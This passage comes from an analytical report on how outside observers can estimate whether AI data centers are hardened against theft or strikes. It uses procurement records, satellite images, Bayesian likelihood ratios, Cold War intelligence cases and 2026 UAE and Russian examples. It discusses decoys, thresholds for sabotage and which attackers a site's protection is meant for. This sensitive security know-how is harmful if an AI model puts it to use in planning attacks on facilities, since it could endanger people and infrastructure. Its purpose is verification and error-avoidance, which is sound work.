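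Access soon got worse. The Strategist reported in 2018 that censors had already taken many tenders and government pages offline, but the institute's researchers had saved copies in the Internet Archive. Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, deleted its posts about its work in Xinjiang after a trade publication used them as evidence, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*. In late 2019, after leaks of classified papers, people in contact with government workers said officials were destroying documents. Macau Daily Times' *AP Exclusive* (2019) also describes orders to keep all camp records on databases disconnected from the internet.

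Censorship can also leave clues. *Blanked-Out Spots On China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* explains how BuzzFeed News reporters found camps using the areas that China's Baidu had blanked out on its online maps. A missing tender is less helpful unless someone knows it existed, so an observer should save every relevant record when it first appears.

I expect fewer tenders for a hardened AI site than Xinjiang's local governments issued. They had to find ordinary contractors quickly, and at first had little reason to think foreigners were reading their tenders. A government that expects rivals to watch its data centers can pick contractors privately from the start.

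### What Epoch AI used at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) drew on a more varied set of records to estimate the computing power of a Huawei AI data center campus in Inner Mongolia, China. Most of the evidence about the buildings came from satellite images. Three zones contained nearly identical three-story buildings, but one had far fewer cooling towers, so its buildings probably didn't hold powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings, whose cooling equipment suggested 286 MW of IT power.

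Images also helped show which buildings were running. Vapor hung over a cooling tower at one building, and in other images, colored blurs on the fans suggested they were turning.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used records for details that the images couldn't show. Huawei's documents indicated that the campus had servers designed for training and running large models. For a building with no sign of activity, Epoch AI used a local government notice that officials had completed a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026. It took this to mean that the structure was finished and allowed three more months to install servers.

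Another record changed the power estimate considerably. Racks in the surrounding district were reportedly about 76 percent full, and 76 percent of 286 MW is about 217 MW, almost exactly the 216 MW that Epoch AI expects the four buildings to be using in December. The 76 percent is a district average, so it may not apply to Huawei's buildings.

The final estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips in operation, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. It depended on estimates of Huawei's chip sales because the researchers had no delivery list for the site.

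The study was about computing power, and the evidence it describes wouldn't help much with questions about protection. Somebody in local government presumably had drawings of the building, for example, but the public notice for the acceptance filing showed only that an official step was complete.

### Why a record may not match a site

Large buyers often order equipment in bulk and decide later where to put it. China Telecom bought 40,000 servers for about $1.7 billion in 2026, according to Liu's *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance* (2026). In November the company issued another tender, for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, which Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026) presents as evidence of what China is installing. Such tenders help observers estimate national capacity. But if a company with dozens of sites ordered a thousand shielded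 racks this way, an observer would know that some site had better theft protection, but not which one.

Construction records are also harder to interpret where several projects share a construction area. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a visit to a campus in a zone where a local report counted nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data center projects. A concrete plant there could supply several of them, so its total output would be a poor guide to how much concrete went into any one roof.

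Construction records may not name the company an observer is looking for. Developers often apply for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. For example, xAI's turbine permit in Memphis went to CTC Property. The campus that Tan and colleagues visited has two tenants, described only as internet giants. At another site in the same region, the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. An observer could misjudge a site's purpose if the landlord's records don't identify the tenant.

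A tender is also only a plan. Axios' *Scoop* (2019) reported that Chinese schools in a World Bank program drew up procurement documents in 2017 that included surveillance equipment. That purchase didn't go ahead. Contractors can substitute cheaper products too, so an order or delivery record is better evidence than a tender, and a photograph of the installed item is better still.

Some owners might want outsiders to find a misleading tender. A government that hopes to deter an attack could issue a tender for concrete shelters and never finish them. Comparing the tender with later images would show that a shelter in the yard was missing, but not that a layer of concrete inside a roof was missing.

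Classified contracts are the hardest gap to deal with because governments can keep the most sensitive specifications out of public tenders, and the sites that most need those specifications are the ones an observer cares most about. If a municipal data center's other purchases are public, finding no order for blast valves is decent evidence that it has none. The same finding is almost no evidence for a military data center, whose order could be classified.

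Generic descriptions such as "reinforced door", "concrete works" and "ventilation equipment" could each refer to protection against theft, protection against strikes or neither. As with walls, the specification or test standard is much more useful.

### Declared designs and inspectors

Most of these problems would be smaller if an owner declared the design and let inspectors check it. States already give the International Atomic Energy Agency design information for nuclear plants, and its inspectors visit to confirm that the buildings match.

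While a data center is being built, inspectors could measure the roof before and after the concrete pour, check the reinforcement and follow the cooling pipes from each yard. Once it is finished, they could drill a small core or use ground-penetrating radar to estimate a slab's thickness. These checks would be far better evidence of strike protection than an order for concrete. Inspectors could also confirm that a shielded room exists, but they couldn't tell from a single visit whether staff follow the two-person rule every day.

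Owners would have good reasons to refuse, because the same drawings could help someone plan an attack or a break-in. An agreement might therefore limit inspectors to a few specified measurements and keep them away from the servers. Inspection would also cover only declared sites. A government could open one campus to inspectors and harden an undeclared one, so rivals would still need satellite images and purchasing records to look for it.

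## Weigh the indicators and estimate the chance of error

Without inspectors, an observer has to judge a site from inconclusive images and records. Intelligence analysts sometimes use Bayes' rule to combine such evidence. They start with an estimate of how common something is and adjust it for each new piece of evidence.

The method needs a question whose possible answers exclude each other, as the CIA's Schweitzer explained in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*. A site can have theft protection, strike protection, both or neither, so it is better to ask a yes-or-no question about each kind and weigh every feature separately for each question. An observer who instead asked which of the two a site has would count a shielded room as evidence against a hardened roof, although an owner who bought one may well have bought the other.

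### From a base rate to an estimate

The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If 10 percent of comparable sites have strike protection, the odds for any one of them are 10 to 90, or about 0.11, before anyone has looked at it. That 10 percent is the base rate, and the odds it gives are the prior odds. Each feature, or indicator, then has a likelihood ratio:

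likelihood ratio = share of protected sites with the feature ÷ share of unprotected sites with it

If the indicators are independent, the observer can simply multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio × …

and turn the result back into a probability:

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick's account of CIA research on the method, gives the example of a country moving troops to its border. If that is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. A feature that is equally common at protected and unprotected sites has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the estimate, however impressive it looks.

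Much evidence is weak. In Schweitzer's example, an analyst first estimates a 10 percent chance that Israel is planning a major attack on Syria. Israel's finance minister then says the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark is 99 percent likely if an attack is coming and 80 percent likely if not, so the estimate rises only to 12 percent.

The table applies the same arithmetic to strike protection at a data center. The ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often these features appear at protected and unprotected sites.

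| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability of strike protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | | 0.11 | 10% |
| Spare chillers | 1.2 | 0.13 | 12% |
| Double fence | 1.1 | 0.15 | 13% |
| Heavy overhead cover on outdoor equipment | 20 | 2.9 | 75% |

The first two features barely change the estimate, because ordinary owners buy them too. The cover changes it a lot, but one in four sites with this evidence would still have no strike protection.

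A ratio of 20 could mean that 60 percent of protected sites have heavy cover and only 3 percent of unprotected ones do. If local codes made such cover common, so that 12 percent of unprotected sites had it, the ratio would fall to 5 and the final figure to about 42 percent. The base rate matters just as much. In a war zone, where perhaps half of all sites have strike protection, the same three features would give about 96 percent with the original ratios.

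A base rate should be recent and come from sites of similar size and ownership in the same country. The rate in Russia has probably risen since Ukraine struck the Yandex data centers in October. That attack differs as evidence from a concrete shelter because it may cause owners to build protection, while a shelter is a result of their building it. Zlotnick warns that analysts handle such causes badly. President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against putting missiles in Cuba were meant to keep them out, but an analyst applying the method mechanically could have read the warnings as a sign that missiles were coming. The simplest solution is to raise the base rate after a nearby attack and leave the attack out of the list of indicators.

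For theft protection, the same three features need different ratios. Spare chillers might have a ratio of 1 and a double fence 1.5. Heavy cover might also have 1.5, since an owner who pays for one kind of protection is more likely to pay for the other. From a base rate of 10 percent, these ratios give a 20 percent chance of theft protection, and an order for shielded racks with a ratio of 20 would raise that to about 83 percent. These figures are also made up. Multiplying the chances of the two kinds of protection would not give the chance that a site has both, because the two tend to go together.

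### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the observer sees a concrete shelter in a satellite image and then finds the tender for it. Someone who has seen the shelter would already expect a tender to exist, so finding it adds little evidence. Multiplying the odds by 20 for each would raise the estimate from 13 percent to 98 percent, which is too high.

The second ratio should compare only sites where the observer has already seen something that looks like a shelter. Among those, a tender for thick reinforced concrete might turn up at half of the protected sites and a quarter of the others, since some apparent shelters are ordinary indoor substations. The tender's ratio is then 2 and the estimate about 85 percent. Schweitzer's team used a cruder rule. An analyst who thought two items overlapped rated only one of them, which loses some information but avoids the worst mistakes.

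News reports are easy to count twice, because five articles about a bunker may all rely on one photograph.

Features that look separate can also share an innocent cause. An owner who follows a strict storm code may build a thick roof, strong walls and covered generators. Once the roof and walls have ruled out an ordinary light building, a storm code may be the only innocent explanation left. Covered generators are then nearly as likely without strike protection as with it. Zlotnick found the same problem in crisis warning. If a large country has already threatened a small neighbor and put its forces on alert, troops at the border fit a policy of intimidation almost as well as a planned invasion, so the ratio is close to 1.

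An observer can guard against this by splitting "no strike protection" into its likely versions, such as an ordinary building, a storm-resistant one and one that keeps its equipment indoors because of the heat. The observer then has to compare each new feature with the versions that earlier evidence has not ruled out.

### When a feature is missing

An absence has its own likelihood ratio:

ratio for an absence = share of protected sites where an observer wouldn't find the feature ÷ share of unprotected sites where an observer wouldn't find it

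With the figures above, an observer would find no heavy cover at 40 percent of protected sites and 97 percent of unprotected ones. The ratio of about 0.41 would lower the estimate from 13 percent to about 6 percent.

The observer learns much less from finding no signs of indoor security. Suppose outsiders can find some trace of it, such as an order for shielded doors, at 2 percent of the sites that have theft protection and 0.1 percent of those that don't. Finding a trace would be strong evidence, again with a ratio of 20. But finding none has a ratio of 98 ÷ 99.9, or about 0.98, and lowers a 10 percent estimate only to 9.8 percent. Two indicators that are equally strong evidence when found can therefore differ greatly in strength when not found, depending on how likely the observer was to find the feature if it existed.

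For the same reason, finding no cover is informative only if the images could have shown it. If a lack of images from the construction period cut the chance of seeing cover to a quarter of its usual value at both kinds of site, finding none would lower the estimate only from 13 percent to about 11 percent. The age of the images also matters, because an owner can put up a steel cage in weeks and a yard that was empty last year may have one now.

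Analysts tend to overlook what didn't happen because reports describe only what did. To correct for this, Schweitzer had analysts rate one more item, the likelihood that only the reported events would occur and be seen if each explanation were true.

### Bejucal, 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba but couldn't find the nuclear warheads. On October 16, the CIA's deputy director, Marshall Carter, told Kennedy about an unusual facility at Bejucal, south of Havana, which the agency had been watching since February. It had antiaircraft weapons, and it resembled Soviet warhead stores in some ways but differed in many others. Carter called it the "best candidate" for a storage site, according to Naftali and Zelikow's transcript of the White House recording, *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*.

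Within a week the analysts had lost interest in Bejucal, which had only one security fence. Dobbs (2008) notes in *Why We Should Still Study the Cuban Missile Crisis* that similar installations in the Soviet Union had several fences, along with guard posts. By October 22 the CIA had turned to a site near the port of Mariel that had double fences and guard tents, according to the National Security Archive (2008), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

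Bejucal was the main warhead store. Its stock included 36 one-megaton warheads for missiles that could reach Washington and New York. Dobbs established this decades later from the original reconnaissance film and interviews with Soviet officers. The National Security Archive's account relies on the same research, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. However, the White House recording independently confirms that the CIA had suspected Bejucal from the start.

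Invented numbers can illustrate the analysts' reasoning. If they believed that 95 percent of warhead stores and 20 percent of ordinary ammunition bunkers had multiple fences, seeing only one fence would have a ratio of 5 ÷ 80, or about 0.06, and would lower an even chance that the site held warheads to 6 percent. But their examples were permanent stores in the Soviet Union, and Bejucal was an existing bunker that Soviet troops were using in secret on a distant island. If only half of such improvised stores had multiple fences, the ratio would be 50 ÷ 80 and the estimate would be 38 percent, easily high enough to keep watching the site.

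They also missed a better clue. Low-flying aircraft photographed vans at Bejucal on October 23, 25 and 26. Dobbs writes in *The Photographs That Prevented World War III* that the analysts noted six strange-looking vans but didn't understand what they were for. The CIA didn't connect similar vans, on the deck of the Soviet freighter *Aleksandrovsk*, with the transport of warheads until January 1963. Anderson calls this a belated discovery in *On the Trail of the Alexandrovsk*. Few ordinary ammunition bunkers would have had such vans, so their ratio was probably far higher than that of any fence, but an analyst can't weigh a feature correctly without knowing what it is.

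The government's formal assessment was more careful than the search. The State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*, which three intelligence bodies prepared on October 19, reported no evidence of a working warhead store but advised readers to assume that warheads could already be in Cuba. It also identified an "especially secure" port where they might have been unloaded. A ship carrying the 36 warheads had docked at Mariel two weeks earlier.

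The analysts wanted to know what a bunker contained, not how well its owner had protected it. But an observer of data centers could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a valuable site must have an impressive fence. Estimates based on well-known American campuses could be badly wrong for a converted warehouse or a secret government project.

### Kumchang-ri, 1998–1999

The opposite error occurred at Kumchang-ri, North Korea (also spelled Kumchang-ni or Geumchang-ri). North Korea had frozen its plutonium program under a 1994 agreement with the United States. In August 1998 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had found a huge secret underground complex and believed it was the center of an effort to revive the program, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 17 August, 1998* (1998).

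The evidence sounded strong. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* says that satellite photographs had shown tunnels and pipelines, and that the military crew that had built North Korea's main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, was working there. The amount of excavated soil suggested a space big enough for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant, and some observers thought the dams and pipeline were part of a reactor's cooling system. The Federation of American Scientists' page *Kumchangni* adds South Korean reports of high-voltage wire around an artificial lake and a large military force nearby. One South Korean lawmaker claimed that the site would eventually help produce eight to ten nuclear weapons a year.

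Several of these clues amounted to a single piece of evidence. Digging any large tunnel produces a lot of soil, so the soil confirmed the size of the tunnels but not their purpose. The base rate was also a problem. Quinones, a former State Department official who had traveled widely in North Korea, argued in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country put all kinds of facilities underground and that the United States should inspect the site before drawing conclusions. Others disagreed. One reply, in the Nautilus Institute's *Discussion of NAPSNet Forum #21* (1998), accepted that underground construction was routine there but pointed out that officials had discounted earlier reports and were taking this one seriously.

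Even within the government, the evidence was less clear than the first report suggested. A week later, the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 24 August 1998* (1998) cited a source who said experts at the Defense Intelligence Agency had cautiously concluded that the tunnels might have an industrial or military purpose unrelated to the nuclear program.

North Korea at first demanded $300 million for access. In May 1999 it let in a 14-member American team, which measured and filmed the tunnels over several days. *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999) reprints the State Department's report, which says that nearly all of the tunnels were still bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment.

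An empty tunnel isn't conclusive by itself. The department's spokesman acknowledged in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) that the work had not reached the stage at which inspectors would expect to find equipment. The measurements were more useful. FAS reports that the site's size and layout were unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium, though the site could support such a facility after substantial changes. A second visit, which the State Department (2000) announced the following May, found nothing new.

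The purpose of the tunnels is still unclear. NTI cites a defector who said the tunnels vented fumes from a uranium mill about 30 kilometers away. That is only one person's testimony, and even if true, it would not mean that anyone was building a reactor there.

### What each error would cost

The false alarm at Kumchang-ri caused months of tension and put the 1994 agreement at risk, but it ended in an inspection rather than a strike. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access* reported in December 1998 that the suspicion threatened to force the United States to withdraw from the agreement. NTI says North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the first inspection, worth about the $300 million it had demanded, while the Arms Control Association notes that Washington described its food aid as strictly humanitarian.

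AI rivals have no such arrangement for visits. If one wrongly concluded that the other was hardening its data centers, it might harden its own or leave a negotiation. The danger of mistaken sabotage is greatest during construction, when an attacker may feel that time is running out but can't yet tell a heavy roof from an ordinary one.

A government that missed a rival's hardening might discover its mistake only by attacking, and would then have started a conflict without stopping the project. But missing the protection can also prevent a dangerous attack. Dobbs thinks that if Kennedy had known about Bejucal, he might have been tempted to order a raid to seize or disable the nuclear warheads. A raid could have strengthened his position, or it could have led to fighting between American forces and the Soviet troops guarding the warheads.

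A government that overestimates an ally's protection against theft might share a dangerous model with a laboratory that can't keep it safe. If it underestimates that protection, it might withhold useful technology or insist on expensive work that the ally has already done.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If F is the cost of acting on a false alarm and M is the cost of failing to act on a real case, acting makes sense when

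probability of protection > F ÷ (F + M)

If sabotaging a site by mistake would be nine times as bad as missing a hardened one, the threshold for sabotage is 90 percent, and the 75 percent from the worked example is not enough. If a needless request for an inspection is only a quarter as bad as a missed case, the threshold for asking is 20 percent, and even the 42 percent estimate justifies it. The relative harms of these errors are as uncertain as the likelihood ratios, and strike protection isn't by itself a good reason to sabotage anything. But responses that are reversible and do little harm if mistaken need much less evidence.

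### Decoys

An owner can also mislead observers on purpose. An owner who wants to deter an attack has a reason to make the site look better protected than it is, perhaps by covering the transformers with sheet-metal boxes painted to look like concrete. An owner who fears that hardening would provoke a rival has a reason to hide it, perhaps by placing ordinary equipment on top of a thick roof. A government could build a dummy site to draw attention or weapons away from the real one.

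Decoys weaken an indicator by making it more common at unprotected sites. In the worked example, 3 percent of those sites had heavy cover for innocent reasons. If another 9 percent had fake cover, the ratio would drop from 20 to 5 and the estimate from 75 percent to 42 percent, as they did with the local codes. An observer who thinks fakes may be common should lower the estimate even without identifying a particular fake.

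Features that are expensive to fake are more reliable indicators. An owner can add or leave out a second fence for very little money, but a convincing dummy data center needs a substation, cooling equipment and heat. Load banks, which are electric heaters for testing generators, could warm its cooling yard, but they would use as much power as the computers they imitated. A fake roof slab is hard to distinguish from a real one in a single image, though it would need far fewer concrete deliveries.

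The single fence at Bejucal worked like a decoy, but Dobbs doesn't say that the Soviets planned it that way.

The best defense against deception is evidence from sources that one owner can't easily control together. On October 16, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pressed Carter on how the CIA knew what the missiles in Cuba were, because a bad guess would be catastrophic. Carter said they were genuine. They matched missiles that analysts had seen in the Soviet Union, and the CIA knew what those missiles could do from test firings and secret sources. For a data center, an observer might compare images of a shelter with delivery records and an account from someone who worked on it.

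Worrying about deception can cause mistakes too. Zlotnick observes that analysts are more likely to doubt a report when they already doubt its conclusion. In September 1962 a CIA informant at Mariel described rockets more than 20 meters long coming off a Soviet ship. Dobbs writes that an analyst thought the rockets were more likely antiaircraft missiles, which were half that length, because an official estimate had said that nuclear missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy. The informant was right. An observer can reduce this bias by rating a source's reliability before considering what its report would mean for the site.

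### A blind test on known sites

Only a test can replace the invented ratios with real ones. The CIA set a precedent, according to Schweitzer, when it used Bayes' rule to identify military units and installations in photographs. For example, analysts asked how often ten tanks would appear with one type of unit or another. They guessed these probabilities at first and later supplemented the guesses with a study of known units.

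A similar test for data centers would need sites whose protection is known to the organizers but not to the public. Engineers would first check the drawings, visit each site and use definitions fixed in advance to record whether it had theft protection, strike protection, both or neither. The sample should include ordinary commercial sites and the hardest innocent cases, such as halls built to hurricane codes, indoor substations in hot countries and reused mines. It should also include decoys, or at least planted records.

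Analysts would then receive what an outsider could get, with names removed so that they couldn't look up the answers. They would still need to know the local climate and building codes. For each site, they would give separate probabilities for protection against theft and protection against attack. Some would see only images, some only records and some both, which would show how much each source adds. Giving some analysts only images taken after construction would show how much they lose by starting late.

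The organizers would count misses and false alarms separately. They would also check the analysts' probabilities. About three-quarters of the sites rated at 75 percent should turn out to be protected. The test should also record how often analysts *report* heavy cover, because a real observer has only that report to go on, including any mistakes in reading the images.

The sample needs enough strike-protected sites. Schweitzer's group studied several possible wars, but none broke out during the study, so its correct predictions of peace couldn't show whether the method would have warned of a war. A data center test with no strike-protected sites would have the same flaw. The organizers could make half the sample strike-protected and then adjust the results to a realistic base rate. The next table does this for 1,000 sites, assuming that analysts miss 20 percent of strike-protected sites and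 wrongly flag 5 percent of the others.

| Result | 10% of sites protected | 50% of sites protected |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sites flagged | 80 | 400 |
| Protected sites missed | 20 | 100 |
| Unprotected sites flagged | 45 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 6% |

The analysts are equally skilled in both columns, but where protection is rare, more than a third of their alarms are false.

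Small tests would leave a lot of doubt. If analysts made no false alarms at 30 unprotected sites, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 10 percent. Likelihood ratios need even more data. Suppose the organizers found heavy cover at 3 of 100 unprotected sites and knew that 60 percent of protected sites have it. They would estimate the ratio at 20, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 7 to nearly 100.

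Fewer than a hundred hardened AI data centers probably exist today, so the organizers could use other buildings, such as protected telephone exchanges, military command centers and sheltered substations. The results might not fully apply to a hall with hundreds of megawatts of cooling. Owners would also want a promise of anonymity. Publishing only the totals would protect them and still give outsiders the error rates.

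## Judge which attacker the protection is meant for

An observer who concludes that a site probably has strike protection still doesn't know whom its owner fears. A good first step is to work out which weapons the protection could withstand, because that depends on concrete, rock and distance rather than on anyone's motives. The United Arab Emirates and Russia are useful cases because both have been rethinking how to protect data centers since drones hit some on their territory in 2026.

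### Grading protection by attacker

The table groups attackers by the weapons they could bring.

| Attacker | Likely means | Protection that could make a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals and small groups | Commercial drones flown from nearby | Netting, screens, patrols outside the fence |
| A regional enemy | Long-range attack drones and some missiles | Fragment walls, concrete shelters, jammers, interceptors, distance |
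| A major power | Many accurate missiles, heavy bombs, hackers, recruits among the staff | Halls deep in rock with protected power and cooling, or many sites that can take over from each other, plus strong theft protection |

The evidence about protection is much better for attacks by regional enemies than for attacks by major powers. Russia has attacked Ukraine's transformer shelters many times with drones and missiles, but nobody has tested a hardened data center against a major power's full arsenal.

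The table can suggest the strongest attacker a site might withstand, but not which attacker its owner had in mind, because a hall deep in rock stops small drones as well as stronger weapons. A site's strength is better evidence of the owner's intent when the owner paid extra for it and a cheaper option would have dealt with the known threat.

Hackers and recruits are in the last row because sabotage under MAIM starts with covert interference, which a thick roof can't prevent. Many measures against theft also keep intruders from corrupting a training run, so an owner preparing for sabotage by a major power would want theft protection too, while an owner worried only about drones wouldn't need it.

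### The UAE campus

The UAE-US AI Campus was planned as a single 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometer) site in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity. On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was revising the plan because of the Iran war. The story, published in The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), relies on six anonymous sources, who described some measures as more certain than others.

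| Measure | Status in September | Sources | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gigawatt at the original site | Going ahead, with some changes against air attack | Two | The halls, since work began in 2025, and any large additions |
| The rest spread over several sites | Likely | Four | Nothing until builders clear new land |
| Interceptors and jammers | Being worked into the redesign | Three | Radars and launchers once they arrive, but probably not jammers |
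| Blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling | Likely | One | Heavy walls and columns during construction, extra equipment yards later |
| Some halls underground | Under consideration | Four | Pits and concrete boxes during construction |
| Halls for the most sensitive data inside mountains | Under consideration | Two | Tunnel entrances and heaps of rock |

Before September, satellite images could have shown outsiders the first halls going up, but not a redesign that existed only on paper. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan. G42, the Emirati AI company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned and the specifics were under continuous review. That is consistent with the sources' account, because the first phase could continue while officials redrew the rest.

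*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) presented the split as fact on the same day that Reuters called it likely. Anyone keeping a file on the site should record the status given in the original report.

More recently, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that two buildings, for the first 200 megawatts, were complete. That is only 4 percent of the planned total, and it does not settle whether the rest will be split up. The developer is also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, but this does not appear to be the first of the dispersed sites. It seems to be the center that the Federation of American Scientists followed in satellite images. If so, its location can't be a response to Iran's attacks, because its builder broke ground in October 2024, well before the war.

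The same reasoning applies to the two finished buildings, which were complete about nine months after the March strikes. Data centers usually take much longer to build, so engineers had probably designed the foundations and columns before the war. Any protection added since then is more likely to be a wall or a cage than a much heavier frame. Images from early 2026 could help check this.

The reported measures fit the threat from Iran well, since it fired both missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened the campus and included a map of its supposed location. In October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed.

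Even the mountain halls could be meant to protect against Iran. The UAE's mountains are in the north and northeast, closer to Iran than the campus is, so an owner who moved there would give up distance for the protection of rock. Stopping most attack drones doesn't take that much protection, but Iran also has ballistic missiles.

Air defenses near the campus would be harder to interpret. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. A missile launcher there might protect the base, the data center or both. A launcher beside one of the new sites, far from any base, would be a better sign that it was meant to defend the computers.

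Even if the rest of the project were spread out, the first gigawatt, a fifth of the total, would still be in one place. An owner who expects occasional Iranian attacks and has interceptors nearby might accept that, but it would be a strange choice for one mainly preparing for a strike by a major power.

### Russia after the October strikes

Ukrainian drones first hit a Yandex data center on October 8, and by October 25 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development had approved recommendations for protecting such sites. In between, drones also attacked data centers belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the internet company VK.

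The newspaper Kommersant saw the document, and its summary, *Минцифры утвердило рекомендации по защите от БПЛА для участников рынка ЦОДов* (2026), lists three categories of critical data center. K1 covers strategic sites whose loss could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more. K2 covers regional and industry systems that could be down for four hours or more. K3 covers corporate sites whose loss would mainly hurt their owners.

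The category determines how strong the building should be. Antipov (2026) explains in *Серверы уходят в бункеры. Российский интернет готовится к новой реальности* that the ministry prefers underground, rock or bunker sites for the most important government systems. K2 sites can be in solid buildings above ground, and K3 sites in ordinary ones. Planners should also consider the distance to the national border, airfields, power plants and major roads.

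The ministry recommends making existing sites less visible from the air and adding nets, sensors, jammers and structures that protect the halls, power and cooling from fragments and blast. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) notes that the recommendations apply regardless of who owns the site. But the ministry has not said publicly which parts will be binding, or by when.

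A week later, Vedomosti's *«Ростелеком» займется строительством подземных дата-центров* (2026) reported that Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, was discussing an underground data center project with the mining company Nornickel. Rostelecom would contribute the data center business and Nornickel its experience of building underground.

Burial is the last of three levels of protection that Rostelecom has in mind. According to Kommersant's *«Ведомости» узнали о работе «Ростелекома» и «Норникеля» над подземными ЦОДами* (2026), an executive described the other two as a backup site with copies of the data and a system spread over several distant sites. The company chooses among the three based on a client's needs and budget. Sources quoted in Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026) said that an underground site could withstand drones and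 "certain missile strikes". This fairly modest claim suggests that the protection is meant for a regional attacker.

| Measure | Status | First public trace | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomsday" backup centers | A Rostelecom executive called for them | Statement, mid-October | Nothing yet |
| Lower visibility from the air | Recommended | Ministry document, October 25 | Covers over equipment, though not what is underneath |
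| Walls and shelters | Recommended | Ministry document, October 25 | Most of the work, if owners do it |
| Jammers | Recommended | Ministry document, October 25 | Usually nothing |
| Underground or bunker sites | Recommended for strategic centers | Ministry document, October 25 | Pits or tunnel entrances, but little at an old mine |
| Netting | Operators have begun installing it | Press report, October 26 | Poles and frames, but rarely the mesh |
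| Rostelecom and Nornickel's site | In talks | Company sources, November 2 | Nothing until work starts |
| New centers in Siberia and the Far East | Plans due by the end of 2026 | Presidential order, reported in November | Cleared land and new power lines |

The report of netting in The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) is the best evidence here that operators are acting on the threat. An analyst with frequent high-resolution images might have been able to confirm it in October. Nothing else in the table would have been visible then, unless an owner had started early.

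Camouflage also suggests that the owner is worried about an attacker less capable than a major power. It may confuse a drone that steers by camera, but a major power could still find an existing data center in years of archived satellite images, however well the owner covered it now.

A site's location can also suggest which attacker its protection is meant for. Kemerovo, one of the two coal regions in the presidential order, is roughly 3,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Moving a site there would make it much harder for Ukrainian drones to reach, but would do little to protect it from a country with intercontinental missiles.

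But safety may not be the main reason for going there. Trapnell (2026), in *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans*, connects President Putin's order to the Ukrainian strikes, but also says it followed a September trip to Vladivostok, before those strikes began. Electricity is increasingly scarce around Moscow, while the coal regions have plenty of energy and land. A new center in Kemerovo could be there for power, safety or both.

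A data center in a "mine" can also be less protected than it sounds. The governor of Kemerovo has suggested putting data centers in abandoned mines, which could help with cooling and protect against strikes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Russia considers turning exhausted coal mines into data centers*, describes a proposal to use exhausted open pits in Russia, where some coal mines are 300 meters deep. A hall at the bottom of an open pit would be far below the surrounding land but would have no rock above it.

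### What timing can add

Invented figures can show why hardening is a weaker sign of a bid for AI dominance after a recent attack. Suppose 5 percent of large AI projects are such bids. The other columns give the assumed share of each kind of project at which an observer would see the feature.

| What the observer sees | Bids for dominance | Other projects | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
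| Hardening without a known threat | 30% | 5% | 6 | 24% |
| Hardening after a drone attack nearby | 70% | 60% | 1.2 | 6% |
| New halls deep in rock after a drone attack nearby | 10% | 3% | 3.3 | 15% |

After an attack, nearly everyone has a reason to harden their sites, so hardening barely changes the estimate. Trapnell cites an estimate from The Moscow Times that the sites hit in October held about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. Antipov reports that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a site. An owner who thought another such month was likely could easily justify that added cost as insurance.

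Timing is evidence of a defensive motive only if the attack came before the owner decided to add the protection. Netting can go up within days of an attack, but a newly dug hall takes much longer. If one opened in Russia in early 2027, its owner must have started well before October 2026, so the Yandex strikes could not be the reason.

An early start would not prove ambition either, because owners may foresee a war or simply prefer to build in bunkers. ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026) lists several underground projects that predate the strikes. One is a commercial data center near Moscow in a bunker that the Soviet military gave up in the early 1990s. Another is a cloud site 50 meters underground in Israel, which Oracle announced in 2021.

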